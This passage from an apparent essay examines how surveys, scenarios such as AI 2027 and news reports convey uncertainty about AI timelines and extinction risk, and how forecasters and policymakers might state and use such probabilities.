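| Major rise in living standards | 20.2% | 16.4% | 3.7% | 59.7% |
| Major harm to democracy | 27.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligent machines that people cannot control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |
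| AI that does all types of jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |

Fors Connolly and colleagues call the last development, AI that does every job, AGI. Fewer respondents expected it than expected uncontrollable superintelligence. This is odd, because if a machine is far more intelligent than people, it ought to be able to do their jobs. At least one respondent in twenty must have expected the superintelligence but not AGI.

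That is not necessarily a contradiction, because a superintelligent computer might have no hands, and some people may think a machine can never be a good priest or nurse. The word "jobs" also moved AI researchers' forecast from 2047 to 2116 in the 2023 survey. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made respondents more sceptical too.

Compared with the researchers, the Swedish public may not have been unusually sceptical. A researcher who shared the combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2116 could have answered the Swedish question either way.

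The averages also hide a divided public. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found three:

- **Optimists (47%).** Nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- **Ambivalent people (42%).** Most also expected medical breakthroughs, but 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
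- **Sceptics (11%).** They expected little change of any kind, good or bad.

The overall figure of 34% for uncontrollable superintelligence is not typical of either of the two large groups. People with more education were more likely to be optimists, but the optimists and the ambivalent group did not clearly differ in how they rated their own knowledge of AI. Better-educated people may be more optimistic because they expect to gain more from AI, rather than because they know more about it.

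### "Moderate risk" and "worry"

The pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, when warnings from Anthropic staff were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to Interia's Polish report *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*.

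Politico added up the first three groups and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Including people who see a very small risk, since they also think it could happen, would raise the figure to 78%, while counting only those who think it almost certainly will happen would lower it to 17%.

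Two invented sets of probabilities show how little the options reveal about what people believe:

| Answer | Share of adults | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 20% | 1% |
| Very small risk | 15% | 1% | 0.001% |
| No risk | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Median** | | **20%** | **1%** |
| **Mean** | | **37%** | **21%** |

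The median person who answered chose "moderate risk", so the public's median probability depends on what people meant by that phrase. The median AI researcher in the 2024 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If "moderate risk" means 20%, the American public's median is twice the researchers', and if it means 1%, it is a tenth of theirs. The public's mean changes less between these readings because much of it comes from people who chose "almost certain", the only option above zero with a fairly clear meaning.

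Question wording can also make the American and Swedish publics look further apart than they are. Someone who gives a disaster a 20% chance would probably choose "moderate risk" in the American poll and so join the 63%. The same person would probably answer the Swedish yes-or-no question about uncontrollable superintelligence by saying that it will not happen, and so join the 66%. The surveys covered different events and were two years apart, but identical beliefs could have produced both results.

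Questions about worry are an even less direct measure of the probability people assign to an outcome. In a poll of 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the headline of a video about the poll, CBS News wrote that most Americans "think AI will harm humans". But a parent may worry about a child's flight without expecting the plane to crash, and worse outcomes justify worry at lower probabilities.

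Results on roughly the same fear vary widely with the question:

- In late 2025, 27% of 51,993 Americans worried about AI going rogue and destroying civilisation, the lowest-ranked fear in an Anthropic survey described in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Job losses came first, at 64%.
- In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.
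- In the same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

Opinion did change over this period. In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely moved from 45%. But a "potential threat" is easier to be concerned about than the end of humanity, and people who see a long list of fears may give more weight to those that affect them more directly. Only polls that repeat the same wording, as YouGov's do, can distinguish a change in opinion from the effect of a different question.

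### What happens to "don't know"

Many members of the public have no forecast to give, and pollsters differ in how they handle these respondents. Leaving them out of the results makes every other answer look more common.

| Survey | Treatment of people without an answer | Published result | Result with the other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US adults | Left out | 39% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 31–34% |
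| Sweden | Left out | 34% expect uncontrollable superintelligence | 31% |
| Politico | Counted | 48% want to pause AI development | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Counted | 39% say AI is having a negative impact on society | 78% |

The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a report on a poll of 1,277 adults. Half were not sure or did not answer, and only 11% said that AI was having a positive impact. A journalist could truthfully write that four in ten Americans think AI is harming society, or that almost eight in ten of those with an opinion do.

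In Anthropic's survey, 12% to 21% of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question. The staff could skip questions but could not choose "don't know". Some staff who would have chosen it probably gave an answer instead, so the two groups' percentages are not quite comparable.

More people are excluded when a calculation needs several answers from the same person. Anthropic asked about half of the adults, or roughly 5,500 people, for forecasts for 2030. Only 3,259 of them gave all the answers needed for the economic model, compared with 1,093 of the 1,334 staff. The 5.4% growth figure therefore excludes about four in ten of the adults asked, compared with about two in ten of the staff.

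Undecided respondents are unlikely to be typical. In the Politico poll, 22% of respondents did not know whether to pause AI development, but the share was only 16% among Donald Trump's voters and 13% among Kamala Harris's. It must have been well above 22% among everyone else, including people who did not vote. Leaving out the undecided therefore gives too much weight to people who follow politics.

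The Swedish survey had no "don't know" option, and between 7% and 9% of respondents left each question blank. Others who had no idea probably ticked "will not" because it did not require them to choose a date.

### Later, less likely or less certain

An example with four hypothetical people shows why it is hard to tell what makes up a gap between public and expert expectations. Each person gives the chance that AI will reach some milestone by each of three dates, and the chance that it ever will.

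| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Ever | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lea, an expert | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 2035 |
| Max, who expects it ten years later | 0% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 2045 |
| Nora, who thinks it half as likely | 10% | 40% | 45% | 45% | None |
| Omar, who is less certain of the date | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 2035 |

All four say no if a pollster asks whether AI will reach the milestone by 2030. Max, Nora and Omar all give a lower chance than Lea that it will happen by 2040, each for a different reason. Omar gives a higher chance than Lea for 2030, because he is unsure of the date and has to allow for an early one. To tell these people apart, a survey needs to ask about at least two dates and about whether AI will ever reach the milestone.

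There is good evidence that more of the public than of experts rules out major advances. Between 19% and 40% of US adults, depending on the task, told Anthropic that AI would never be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, while at most 2% of its staff said so about any task. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and someone who thinks a development has a 30% chance may well answer "never" or "will not". But such a large difference is hard to explain unless many people think the advances less likely than the staff do.

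The evidence does not show whether the public considers an AI catastrophe more likely than experts do. The public's estimates of extinction risk may be higher or lower than the experts', depending on what "moderate risk" means or whether a survey asks for percentages or odds.

**A later date.** The evidence here is mixed. Of the adults who answered Anthropic's question about a Nobel-level discovery, 61% did not expect AI to be capable of making one by 2030. At most 40% can have said "never", so at least 21% expected it after 2030. LEAP's public sample gave a median year of 2037, later than the experts' median. That could come from people like Max, who expect everything later, or from a mixture of people who expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks soon and people who doubt it ever will.

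The Swedish survey has separate questions on whether AI will reach a given capability and when, and most of the scepticism is about whether it will. Among the people who thought that AI would do all types of jobs as well as humans, 46% expected it within ten years and only 19% after more than 20. These figures contradict Fors Connolly and colleagues' statement that the public projected AGI beyond 20 years. Their description fits uncontrollable superintelligence better, since 32% of those who expected it chose more than 20 years.

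Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, and a separate group of experts answered the same questions. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* notes that, in question after question, a larger share of the public than of the experts said they were not sure.

Having no forecast is different from having an uncertain one. Someone who has never thought about AI may choose "not sure", while an expert who thinks AGI could come at any time between 2028 and 2100 is very uncertain but can still give a median. Pew's result shows that a larger share of the public than of experts is unwilling or unable to answer, but not that members of the public who do make forecasts spread their probability more widely than experts do.

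LEAP collects percentiles that could show whether the public or the experts are more certain, but the Forecasting Research Institute published only the medians for the 2026 task lengths. If the public's typical range around its median of 3 hours turned out to be narrower than the experts' range around 3.4 hours, the public would be more certain despite expecting slower progress.

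## What readers take from a published forecast

Readers can miss a forecaster's uncertainty even when the forecaster publishes a full range of dates. This happened with AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company's AI systems advance during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. In one of its two endings, AI destroys humanity. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

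### One year in the title, decades in the forecast

The group published its probabilities separately on the same website. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this happens in 2027.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
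|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians are later than the date in the story. Lifland's figures imply that he put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 between 10% and 50%.

The *AI 2027* team chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, which can come before the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, also had a median of 2027 for AGI when the team began writing, but he moved it to 2028 shortly before publication. The team considered setting the story a year later, but this would have required a lot of rewriting without changing the story's implications. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile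 fast scenario, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower. In the scenario itself, a footnote gave the difference between the most likely year and the medians. The team added a note to the foreword in November 2025, seven months after the launch.

A scenario also has to be specific about things that nobody can predict. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely option on the main points, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals of the AI systems. As with Carlsmith's chain, every added step makes the whole story less likely. Yet details make a story easier to imagine, and people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The details make the date more believable too. A reader who finds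 the events believable also takes in the months given for them, and would have to open another document to learn that the team's ranges extend past 2050.

The authors had good reasons to be concrete. They say that writing out the whole path made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that it lets people check later who was right. Nobody could check a vague forecast such as "AGI may arrive soon" in this way. By August 2026 the authors had checked some of their own predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and counts the prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 as a miss.

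One critic has suggested that a title such as "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore. It would also have attracted less attention, and it could have weakened the warning that 2027 was a real possibility. A subtitle giving the probability of such fast progress would have had smaller drawbacks.

### How newspapers reported the revision

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the shift came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research, including fixing a programming error, and less came from new evidence. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff was mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Kokotajlo widened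 his range in both directions and gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", according to *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner. The trade site TechCentral.ie wrote that his team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

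The group objected to the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which describes three mistakes. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which makes any revision look larger. Several also attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, though they came from Lifland's assumptions. The post also gives both men's medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

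| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years when the articles appeared, but a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have thought it had moved by seven. Both medians moved earlier again within three months, so readers who took the articles as evidence of a lasting shift to later dates were also wrong.

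The journalists had the correct figures, but the authors accept part of the blame because they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. They wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied making a mistake.

Readers can also overlook what a forecast assumes. The 2025 forecast for a superhuman coder excluded government slowdowns, large catastrophes and serious supply problems. In August 2026 the forecasters admitted that they had not made clear whether their later forecasts excluded these too, and that some of them had been assuming different things. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects governments to intervene should expect later dates than theirs. Their next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is named after the year to which they want to delay superintelligence.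 Somebody who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could think that they had changed their prediction by 13 years.

### How people read words and numbers

Many forecasts reach the public in words, and even the people who choose those words may disagree about what they mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to this wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1 (20% to 80%), according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology.

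Institutions have tried to solve this problem by giving words official probability ranges, but their scales differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of them. "Likely" covers 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60% to 90% for NATO.

Lay readers do not follow these scales closely. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes how participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report, two each for "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's authors meant. Their estimates were closer to 50% than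 the authors intended.

EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that letting people consult the IPCC's table defining its probability terms helps only slightly. Budescu and colleagues got better results by printing the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", which brought readers' estimates closer to the official ranges.

Readers tend to interpret verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than the forecaster meant, which matters most for small risks. If a forecaster calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning 2%, and a reader takes this as 20%, the reader's estimate is ten times too high. If the same forecaster calls AGI this century "very likely", meaning 95%, and the reader takes this as 77%, the error is also 18 points, but the estimate is only about a fifth too low. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why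 verbal hedges are a poor way to reassure people about extinction.

*Verbal probabilities* notes that how bad an outcome would be also affects how people interpret the words. A survey from October 2005 suggests that even expert audiences may mistake concern for probability. Public health experts and technology experts estimated how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%, and the technology experts gave higher figures. Baruch Fischhoff, who helped run the survey, thinks the technology experts probably saw how worried the others were and assumed the probability must be high. But the group expected the virus to kill 15% of those infected, so a 10% chance was reason enough to worry. Readers could make the same mistake about an AI researcher who sounds frightened and has a p(doom) of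 5%.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often keep their ranges to themselves because they fear that uncertainty will reduce the public's trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). They varied the topic, the size of the uncertainty and whether they expressed it in words or numbers, then combined the results in a meta-analysis. People noticed the uncertainty when the message gave a range or said explicitly that the figure was uncertain, but not when the only sign was a word such as "about" or "estimated". Trust in the numbers fell slightly overall, but there was little sign that numerical ranges reduced trust.

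In later experiments, described in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), a general statement that uncertainty exists reduced people's trust in information more than a numerical range did. In one of two studies, it also reduced trust in the source. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a sentence such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

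This suggests that "AGI around 2030, but nobody really knows" may be the worst of the common formats for AI forecasts. Readers are likely to miss the word "around", and "nobody really knows" doesn't show how large the uncertainty is. A range such as "2027 to 2050" should make the uncertainty harder to miss and show its size.

These experiments, though, used statistics about measurable facts, such as unemployment. A range for unemployment may span a fraction of a percentage point, and readers know that it is based on counting. An 80% range for when AGI will arrive can span half a century and rest mainly on judgment. Readers may react to it differently, so the results are better evidence for how to word a range than for how much trust a forecaster will keep after publishing one.

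### Summarizing the uncertainty in one forecast

Fischhoff and Davis propose a protocol for reporting both how uncertain an estimate is and why. It starts with the outcome that matters to the decision. The expert then reports how much the observations vary, whether the studies behind the estimate were sound (internal validity), whether their results carry over to the decision maker's situation (external validity), and how strong the underlying science is. Finally, the expert gives one range that accounts for all of this.

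They designed the protocol for scientific studies, but it also fits a forecast that rests on data. Here it is applied to Lifland's 2025 forecast of a superhuman coder, which relied partly on METR's measurements of task length:

| Step | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The leading AI company has a superhuman coder |
| Variability | The task length doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024. The forecast uses 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 |
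| Internal validity | A programming error, found later, made one of the two models' median about nine months too early |
| External validity | Test tasks are simpler than real work, so AI might need to manage test tasks lasting anywhere from 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Strength of the science | No accepted theory. Lifland gives a 45% chance that doublings keep a steady pace, 45% that they speed up and 10% that they slow down |
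| Overall range | 10% by 2026, 50% by 2030, 90% at some time after 2050 |

In the fourth row, getting from 1 month to 1,200 years takes nearly 14 doublings, or about five years at one doubling every 4.5 months. Two people who agree completely about how fast AI improves could therefore differ by about five years because they disagree about what the test measures. A government could narrow this gap by paying for tests that look more like real work, but readers who saw only "2030", or even the range, would not learn that.

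The table is too long for a news story, but a journalist could write in one sentence that Lifland saw about a one-in-ten chance by 2026, an even chance by 2030, and a one-in-ten chance that it would take until well after 2050. That sentence would have been hard to turn into a confident prediction for 2027.

### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

Better presentation cannot help if the number has no basis. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI extinction forecasts have no such basis. They do not object to these forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision makers. But they say a government must justify restricting people's freedom, especially when the restriction harms some people more than others, as a ban on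 companies releasing their models openly would. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

The first is induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Political forecasters have a harder time, but they could treat a possible Greek exit from the euro as one of many failed negotiations or broken agreements. Human extinction from AI has no such reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as one, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

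A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists do this for asteroid impacts larger than any they have observed. They work out how often these should happen from data on thousands of small impacts and the relation between size and frequency. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are future technology and how governments will respond. Some forecasters have estimated the computing power that AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but these estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and do not cover loss of control.

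That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a guess. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the published chart. These figures differ by a factor of at least 100, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

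Even a good record gives little reason to trust a forecaster's guess about a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, but G never goes below 1%, so G would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). G's caution worsens G's score by only about one three-millionth of a point per event on average, while luck typically moves a single score by about 0.2. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better.

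That figure overstates the difficulty, because it applies only if F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck affects both in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough. If all the events had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A forecasting tournament could include that many, so researchers could find out who tends to exaggerate small risks. They would still have to assume that somebody who is good at judging the risk of unlikely floods or bankruptcies is also good at judging the risk of extinction, and there is no evidence for this.

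The essay also gives reasons why the published estimates may be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment. A common scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% if the event happens, but barely penalizes one who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most forecasters share. These are plausible reasons to distrust a high estimate, but they do not establish the correct one.

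### Why leaving the number out does not help

A minister who rejects a costly safety law because extinction seems far-fetched is also relying on a probability, but has not stated it, so nobody can ask where it came from. Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* that if experts do not say how strong their evidence is, decision makers have to guess, and may guess wrong. Some experts avoid numbers because they seem too precise for such weak evidence. Fischhoff replies that this puts the experts' preferences above decision makers' needs.

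Stated probabilities also let readers judge the experts afterwards. H5N1 caused no flu pandemic in the three years the 2005 survey asked about. That outcome would embarrass an expert who had said 70%, but not one who had said 10%. Fischhoff found no such probability in the extensive press coverage, so the public could not tell whether officials had been alarmist.

This part of the reply is weaker for extinction, because checking a forecaster's probabilities takes many events, and human extinction can happen only once. The reply works much better for timelines and for warning signs that might come before a disaster, since many of those forecasts can be checked within a few years.

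How much the unreliability matters also depends on what the policy costs. An inexpensive measure, such as making companies report serious accidents, could be worthwhile whether the risk is 12% or 0.38%. The decision on an expensive measure could depend on which forecaster the government believed, and the government would have no good way to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number alone cannot justify such a policy to the people who would pay for it. The reasons behind the number might justify it, but officials can use those reasons only if forecasters state them along with the number.

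### Planning for more than one date

Uncertainty about timelines does not prevent planning either, but it changes what a good plan looks like. According to one calculation, Kokotajlo's own forecast gives these chances that AI will begin to transform the world in each American presidential term:

| Period | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
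| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Suppose a government is considering a programme to train AI safety inspectors who would be ready in January 2033. An official who remembers only the title *AI 2027* would cancel it as too late. Even on the figures of Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early, the inspectors would have a 37% chance of being ready in time (13% + 24%). The government would also need an emergency plan that works with today's staff, because the 28% chance for the current term is too high to ignore.

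Later AI timelines require different plans because the world will have changed. By 2035 there may be different governments, widespread unemployment caused by AI, or much stronger public feeling about AI, and a law written for today's companies may no longer fit. Some slow work, such as founding institutions, doing basic research or building a political movement, can achieve a great deal given enough time. A one-in-five chance that a book will appear too late reduces its expected value by only about 20%.

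Some people who accept a wide range of dates would still put most of their effort into preparing for the early ones. They argue that an early arrival is more dangerous, because society will have had less time to prepare, and easier to plan for, because the world will still look much as it does now. Work done for an early date is also often useful later, while a training programme that ends in 2033 achieves little if AGI comes in 2028. These are good arguments for an individual or a small group that can do only one thing. A government can do several at once, since its emergency planners and its universities do not compete for the same people. It would need a forecast with a narrow range of dates to justify preparing only for an early arrival or only for a late one, and *AI 2027* does not provide such a range.
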